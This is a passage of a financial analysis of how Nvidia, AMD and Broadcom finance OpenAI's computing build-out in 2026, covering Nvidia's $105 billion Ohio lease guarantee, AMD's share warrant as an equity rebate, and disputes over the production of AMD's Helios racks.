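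Nvidia's best reply to the charge of circular financing is that it can't make enough chips to meet demand. On the August call, Kress said that AI labs had customers but lacked computing power, and that Nvidia could move its hardware to other buyers if a lab failed. She expected supply to limit revenue growth to about 70% in the next fiscal year, although customers' forecasts pointed to "our growth doubling". In a shortage, Nvidia's investments mostly affect who gets the chips and have little effect on how many it sells. Lucent did not have other solvent buyers waiting when its borrowers failed.

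This reply also has limits, even by Kress's own numbers. She expected labs that Nvidia supports with its balance sheet to provide roughly a quarter of its business next year. If the customers' forecasts mean that sales would double, then for every $100 of sales this year, Nvidia would have $200 of orders next year and enough chips to fill $170 of them. The supported labs would take about $43 of those chips. If those labs dropped out, the $30 of unfilled orders could replace about 70% of the loss. This assumes that none of the unfilled orders come from the same labs, and that the other buyers would still want the chips after several leading AI companies had run out of money. As long as the shortage lasts, it makes Nvidia much safer than Lucent was.

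### The Ohio guarantee

After Nvidia's $30 billion investment, OpenAI still had to finance most of its building program, and it had no investment-grade credit rating to help it borrow. In August 2026 Nvidia offered a backstop, which is a promise by a stronger company to pay if a weaker one cannot meet its lease or debt.

SB Energy, a developer owned by SoftBank, is to build a campus at a former uranium plant in Pike County, Ohio, and lease it to OpenAI for 20 years. Nvidia (2026) announced that it would invest $1.5 billion in SB Energy and support the lease of the first 4.25 GW, with an option to support another 3.75 GW. In return, the site will use only Nvidia's computing hardware, with limited exceptions.

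According to The Next Web's *Nvidia is not backing OpenAI's rent. It is backing the buildings*, if OpenAI became insolvent or stopped paying, SB Energy would first have to look for another tenant at the same price, and then for a buyer. Nvidia would pay the remaining shortfall, up to a total of $105 billion. It could also take over the lease, or delay the decision for up to a year while covering the project's costs.

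The title of that article is slightly overstated. According to Nvidia's quarterly report, the guarantees cover defined portions of the lease and power payments, and its blog post adds a commitment on the buildings' remaining value. Neither the guarantees nor the commitment covers the chips, which Nvidia expects to sell for $150 billion to $200 billion per generation. To finance hardware on that scale, Nvidia has arranged for six investment firms to raise more than $500 billion from outside investors.

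| | Buying OpenAI's shares | Guaranteeing the Ohio lease |
|---|---|---|
| Nvidia pays at the start | $30 billion | Nothing |
| OpenAI receives | Cash | A lease that its own credit could not support |
| Nvidia receives | Part of OpenAI | Near-exclusive supply to the site |
| Nvidia loses money if | The shares fall in value | OpenAI defaults and a new tenant or buyer pays too little |
| Most that Nvidia can lose | $30 billion | $105 billion |
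| Nvidia's exposure ends | When it sells the shares | After 20 years, or earlier if OpenAI gets a satisfactory credit rating or ends the lease on its own terms |

Nvidia denies in a blog post that this is circular financing: "No. OpenAI will pay the lease." OpenAI does pay the lease, and Nvidia pays nothing unless OpenAI defaults, but Nvidia's guarantee still makes the purchase of its own chips possible. Hoffman (2026), in *AI labs flock to the Bank of Jensen*, describes Nvidia as in effect lending OpenAI its credit rating, much as Oracle did at Abilene. This fits the clause that ends the guarantee once OpenAI has a good enough rating of its own.

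OpenAI has promised to repay anything Nvidia pays out. State of AI's *Nvidia Just Guaranteed $105 Billion of OpenAI's Rent* (2026) objects that OpenAI would owe this money only after failing to pay its rent, when it would be least able to repay it. The promise could still be worth something if OpenAI missed payments during a temporary cash shortage and then recovered.

News reports in July had put the guarantee at about $250 billion. Nvidia's shares fell 4.5% in a morning, according to Axios' *Nvidia reignites "circular" financing concerns as it weighs OpenAI deal* (2026). The Next Web's *Nvidia reported revenue of $96.2bn for the second quarter* reports that the annual cost of insuring Nvidia's debt against default rose from 0.40% to 0.82% of the insured amount. Hong (2026), in *OpenAI data center deal with Nvidia comes in $145 billion lower*, links the later reduction to investors' worries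 about circular deals.

The reduction looks smaller per gigawatt. The $250 billion was for the whole campus, with a planned 8 GW of computing capacity, or about $31 billion per gigawatt. The final guarantee comes to about $25 billion per gigawatt. Roughly four fifths of the cut came from covering less of the site, and Nvidia can choose to cover the rest later.

The cap is also large compared with the likely rent. At the rate SemiAnalysis estimated for Oracle's lease in Abilene, 20 years of rent on 4.25 GW of buildings would total roughly $100 billion to $130 billion. If prices in Ohio are similar, Nvidia could owe almost all of that, though its exposure falls as OpenAI pays.

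SemiAnalysis had described this kind of deal nine months earlier in *TPUv7*. Google had promised to pay the data center rent of Fluidstack, a small cloud company, if Fluidstack could not. Patel and colleagues wrote that such backstops had become the standard way to finance these projects. They correctly predicted many more, and Google and Broadcom both gave similar support to Anthropic in 2026. But they were too optimistic in considering the financing problem solved. A backstop persuades lenders to lend by moving the risk to the guarantor, and the rising cost of insuring Nvidia's debt suggests that investors noticed the added risk.

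If a tenant defaults, Nvidia plans to find another, since many companies use its chips. Both Nvidia and Oracle would struggle to find new tenants if demand for AI had collapsed, but Nvidia is far better able to absorb a loss. Its operating profit in the first half of its fiscal year was about $117 billion, more than the cap.

As of October 25, 2026, Nvidia could owe up to $118 billion under all its guarantees, about 28% of the revenue it expects for the fiscal year and close to Lucent's proportion in 2000. Nvidia had paid nothing under them, according to EconoTimes' *Nvidia Had Made No Guarantee Payments as of Oct. 25* (2026), but the Ohio guarantee only takes effect when the first buildings open, which SB Energy plans for 2028.

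## AMD's share warrant and Broadcom's custom chip

AMD offers OpenAI shares in AMD for buying its chips, whereas Nvidia pays cash for a stake in OpenAI. On October 5, 2025, the day before AMD and OpenAI announced their deal, AMD issued OpenAI a warrant for up to 160 million AMD shares at one cent each. All of them would cost OpenAI $1.6 million and be worth $96 billion at a share price of $600.

### How OpenAI earns the shares

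OpenAI earns the shares in batches. According to AMD's filing, OpenAI gains the right to the first batch after AMD delivers one gigawatt of its MI450 series of AI chips. To earn the full 160 million, OpenAI or others acting for it must buy six gigawatts. AMD's share price must also reach a series of targets rising to $600, and OpenAI must meet technical and commercial conditions before it can turn its rights into shares. It can then sell the shares, subject to some limits.

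The warrant runs until October 5, 2030, and any shares that OpenAI has not earned by then lapse. They also lapse if AMD has cause to end the supply contract early.

SemiAnalysis calls a discount given in shares an equity rebate. The term fits AMD better than Nvidia, because Nvidia receives OpenAI shares for its money, whereas AMD gives OpenAI its own shares for a cent each in return for orders. The text of the warrant, which AMD attached to the filing, describes it as a "material inducement" for OpenAI to sign the supply contract.

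SemiAnalysis had expected OpenAI to demand a discount. In April 2025, almost six months before the deal, *AMD 2.0* (Patel, Chen and Nishball, 2025) reported that OpenAI was interested in AMD's chips again, provided it got "sweet-heart pricing". At the time, AMD had nothing to match Nvidia's cabinets of 72 connected chips, and its software was much less reliable than Nvidia's. SemiAnalysis expected AMD's first comparable system in the second half of 2026 and thought it could compete with Nvidia's system "if executed properly".

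### The 105% rebate

*Can AMD break the CUDA Moat?* (Shan, Nishball and Xie, July 2026) values the warrant at "close to a 105% equity rebate". On this view, OpenAI would get back everything it spends on AMD's machines, plus about 5%, in AMD stock. The full rebate requires a share price of $600 and enough purchases. The calculation is behind the article's paywall, but if the warrant's $96 billion is 105% of what OpenAI spends, the spending is about $91 billion, or $15 billion per gigawatt over 6 GW.

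That is at the bottom of the $15 to 20 billion range that Bernstein reported for AMD and Broadcom. AMD executives projected more than $100 billion of revenue over four to six years, according to The AI Report's *The OpenAI x AMD Deal* (2025), though this total seems to include business beyond OpenAI's orders.

The price of the hardware offers another check. *AMD Unveils Helios, Its Next-Gen AI Powerhouse* (Mujtaba, 2026) prices Helios, AMD's new rack of 72 chips, at $5 to 5.5 million. If a gigawatt supports about 3,550 Helios racks, the number Foxconn counted for Nvidia's Vera Rubin, the racks would cost $18 to 20 billion.

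| Basis of the estimate | Per gigawatt, billions of dollars | For 6 GW, billions of dollars | $96 billion as a share of the total |
|---|---|---|---|
| SemiAnalysis's 105%, worked backwards | 15 | 91 | 105% |
| Sales figures reported by Bernstein | 15–20 | 90–120 | 80–107% |
| AMD's $100 billion, if all of it came from OpenAI | 17 | 100 | 96% |
| Helios price, at Vera Rubin's power draw | 18–20 | 107–117 | 82–90% |

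SemiAnalysis's figure is therefore at the high end, though even an 80% rebate would be extraordinary. The later gigawatts may also cost more than the first, because OpenAI would buy newer-generation chips for them, and this would lower the percentage.

Shan and colleagues exaggerate when they write that the rebate makes the cost of running AI models on Helios "practically negative". The extra 5% comes to less than $1 billion per gigawatt, which would not pay for a year's electricity, let alone the building.

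The rebate looks even smaller if OpenAI rents. A cloud company could then pay for the racks while OpenAI collected the shares. Microsoft may be one such buyer, since Shan and colleagues expect OpenAI to be the main user of Microsoft's Helios racks. At $600 a share, OpenAI would receive $16 billion of stock for each gigawatt. That would cover a fifth to a third of five years' rent at Patel's prices for Nvidia machines, and should cover somewhat more of the rent for AMD's cheaper machines.

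OpenAI also earns no shares until AMD has delivered the whole first gigawatt, so OpenAI or its cloud providers must first find about $15 billion for the chips. Nvidia's $30 billion, by contrast, was available at once. OpenAI could sell its first AMD shares or borrow against them to help pay for later purchases, but the warrant does little to ease its cash shortage in 2026.

### What the rebate costs AMD's shareholders

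The warrant reduces every other shareholder's portion of AMD, which investors call dilution, whereas a normal discount would reduce AMD's income from each sale. When AMD signed the deal, it had 1.62 billion shares and was worth $267 billion, or about $165 a share, according to figures from the Irish broadcaster RTÉ. If OpenAI earned all 160 million new shares, it would own 9% of AMD.

They would still gain if the deal made AMD at least 10% more valuable. Investors at first expected a much larger increase. AMD's stock rose 24% on the day of the announcement, as The AI Report noted, which added about $64 billion to the company's value. At the new price, all the shares under the warrant were worth about $33 billion.

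The price targets partly protect AMD's shareholders, who give up the most stock only after their own shares have risen sharply. At $600, an AMD share would be worth more than three and a half times its price before the deal. If the stock had stayed at $165, the full 160 million shares would have been worth only $26 billion, or 29% of SemiAnalysis's implied purchase total, and OpenAI could not have earned all of them.

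The weakness of this arrangement is that it rewards OpenAI for any rise in AMD's share price, even one OpenAI did nothing to cause. Much of AMD's growth in 2026 came from ordinary server processors. *AMD Data Center Revenue Soars 97 Percent On AI, EPYC Demand* (Kovar, 2026) reports that sales of these processors to both cloud companies and other businesses more than doubled in the third quarter. When such sales lift the stock, AMD's shareholders pay OpenAI a larger rebate on its AI chips.

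The value of the rebate can also change quickly. EconoTimes' *AMD Reports Record $13.38 Billion Quarter as Options Trade Nears Expiry* (2026) reports that AMD's stock fell 10.9% on October 30, 2026, and another 7.5% on the next trading day, to $466.84. The day before the first fall, it had been at about $566, not far from the last target. Over those two trading days, the potential value of OpenAI's shares fell from about $91 billion to $75 billion, a drop of almost $16 billion, or roughly the price of a gigawatt of AMD's chips.

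AMD gave Meta a warrant for the same number of shares in February 2026, according to a copy of AMD's filing at Boardroom Alpha. Like OpenAI, Meta made a binding commitment to buy only the first gigawatt. If both customers earn all their shares, AMD will issue 320 million, a fifth of the number that existed before the OpenAI deal. At $600 a share, AMD will have given away $192 billion of stock. SemiAnalysis applies its 105% estimate to Meta as well.

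The profit figures that many investors follow show little of this. 东方财富网's *AI算力爆发！AMD财报会* (2026), a summary and partial transcript of AMD's November 2026 earnings call, explains that the customer warrants cause large changes in AMD's official profit, but the company's adjusted results exclude them. AMD can therefore report an adjusted gross margin of 56% while offering two of its largest customers most of their money back in shares.

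### The dispute over Helios

OpenAI cannot earn any shares until the hardware arrives. In February 2026, SemiAnalysis forecast that AMD would not mass-produce Helios until the second quarter of 2027. AMD denied any delay.

In its July article, SemiAnalysis attributed the problems to the rack, but considered the MI455X chip inside it an impressive piece of engineering. The MI455X has 50% more memory than Nvidia's Rubin chip and a slightly higher peak speed. The difficulty is connecting 72 of them. Each chip exchanges data with all the others through twelve switches, over a copper cable backplane with more than 10,000 pairs of wires.

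Electrical signals weaken as they pass through copper, and Shan and colleagues write that the circuits AMD uses to send them are too weak for much of this distance. AMD therefore adds retimers, small chips that receive a fading signal and send out a clean copy. Up to 85% of the connections need them, which comes to more than 550 per rack, while Nvidia's backplane uses none. Retimers use power and add to the cost, and someone has to tune them whenever a new rack starts up.

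Helios also has cables inside its trays, including about 1,700 in each of the six switch trays. Similar cables made Nvidia's GB200 and GB300 systems so hard to assemble that Nvidia designed Vera Rubin without them, but it announced the change too late for AMD to do the same. SemiAnalysis puts the cost of the copper cabling and its connectors at about $69,000 per rack, little more than 1% of the price of a Helios. The main drawback is the time the cables take, because workers have to fit each one in a cramped space and any cable can fail. SemiAnalysis also reported reliability problems with the backplane itself.

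Anyone with engineering knowledge can judge the argument about cables and retimers from the design, but the claim that production was slow rests on SemiAnalysis's private checks with suppliers. Still, the firm had little reason to be unfair to AMD. It had once given AMD no chance of catching up with Nvidia, but in the same article as these criticisms it gave the company "a great chance of success", provided that AMD fixed the rack and gave its software teams enough chips to test on.

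AMD's account that week was much more positive. The Straits Times' *AMD says its newest AI server is in full production* (2026) reported that Helios was in full production and would ship by the end of September. AMD said that OpenAI would start using it in late 2026 and expand through 2027. The two accounts can both be true, because a production line can be fully open while turning out few working racks.

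AMD made its first deliveries on schedule. On November 3, Lisa Su, AMD's chief executive, told analysts that the MI455X had begun shipping in volume in the third quarter and that OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle had their first Helios racks running. According to 东方财富网, she said customers were using them for their latest models and production was growing as planned but still at an early stage. She expected a large increase in the fourth quarter, when Dell, HPE, Lenovo and other manufacturers would also begin shipping the racks.

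AMD's revenue gives a rough idea of how much could have shipped. Its data center business brought in $8.5 billion in the third quarter, and AMD did not expect AI chips to overtake server processors until the fourth. AI chips, including older models, therefore brought in less than $4.3 billion, or less than 0.3 GW at $15 billion per gigawatt. AMD forecast total revenue of about $17 billion for the fourth quarter. If its other businesses hold steady, AI chips could account for up to about $8 billion of that, or roughly another 0.5 GW.

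On these estimates, AMD will deliver at most 0.8 GW to all its customers in the second half of 2026. OpenAI is therefore very unlikely to have its first full gigawatt, or to have earned any shares, by the end of the year.

Whether SemiAnalysis was wrong about mass production depends on how many racks count as mass production. If the fourth-quarter increase is as large as Su expected, AMD will have beaten the forecast by about two quarters. It would be harder to argue that the forecast was wrong if most of the growth comes in the spring of 2027.

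The racks also need working software. In July, the standard open-source programs for running AI models could not yet use one of the most important methods on Helios, which is to spread the parts of a very large model over many chips. AMD had also missed its target for automated nightly tests on the new chip, and SemiAnalysis heard that these would start in October. These delays probably matter less to OpenAI than to a smaller customer, because a leading lab can write much of its own software, and AI now helps with the work. Tom Brown, Anthropic's head of compute, used Claude to get the company's own system running on an earlier AMD chip over a weekend.

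### OpenAI's own chip

Broadcom makes the switches and retimers in Helios, so it also earns money from OpenAI's AMD racks. Its own agreement with OpenAI is for a custom accelerator, an AI chip for one company's workloads. OpenAI designs the chips and the systems around them, while Broadcom develops them and deploys the finished racks.

OpenAI and Broadcom have disclosed no investment, warrant or other exchange of shares, so any saving over Nvidia would have to come from Broadcom's lower price per gigawatt. OpenAI also has to pay its own chip designers, and it can spread that cost over 10 GW only if it buys the full amount. At Bernstein's figures, the 1.3 GW that Broadcom had under contract by June 2026 would be worth $20 to 26 billion.

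If OpenAI could not pay for its chips, Broadcom would have more trouble finding other buyers than AMD or Nvidia would, because few companies would want a chip that OpenAI designed for its own models. AMD could offer OpenAI's Helios racks to Anthropic, Meta or Oracle, and Su says that demand exceeds supply. Microsoft is the most likely exception among buyers for the Broadcom chip, because it has access to the design and runs OpenAI's models for its own customers. SemiAnalysis pointed out this access when it praised the chip. If the chip is as good as SemiAnalysis says, Microsoft could benefit from it without having paid for all of its development, but OpenAI would have to share one of its advantages with a competitor.

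The racks under contract are due in 2027, later than the companies first announced. Work on OpenAI's first custom system has advanced far enough for it to choose the other main components, and on the November call Su said OpenAI had picked AMD's Turin server processors to manage the accelerators. The warrant covers only purchases of AMD's AI chips, so these processors do not count toward it, but their sales could still help AMD's stock reach $600.
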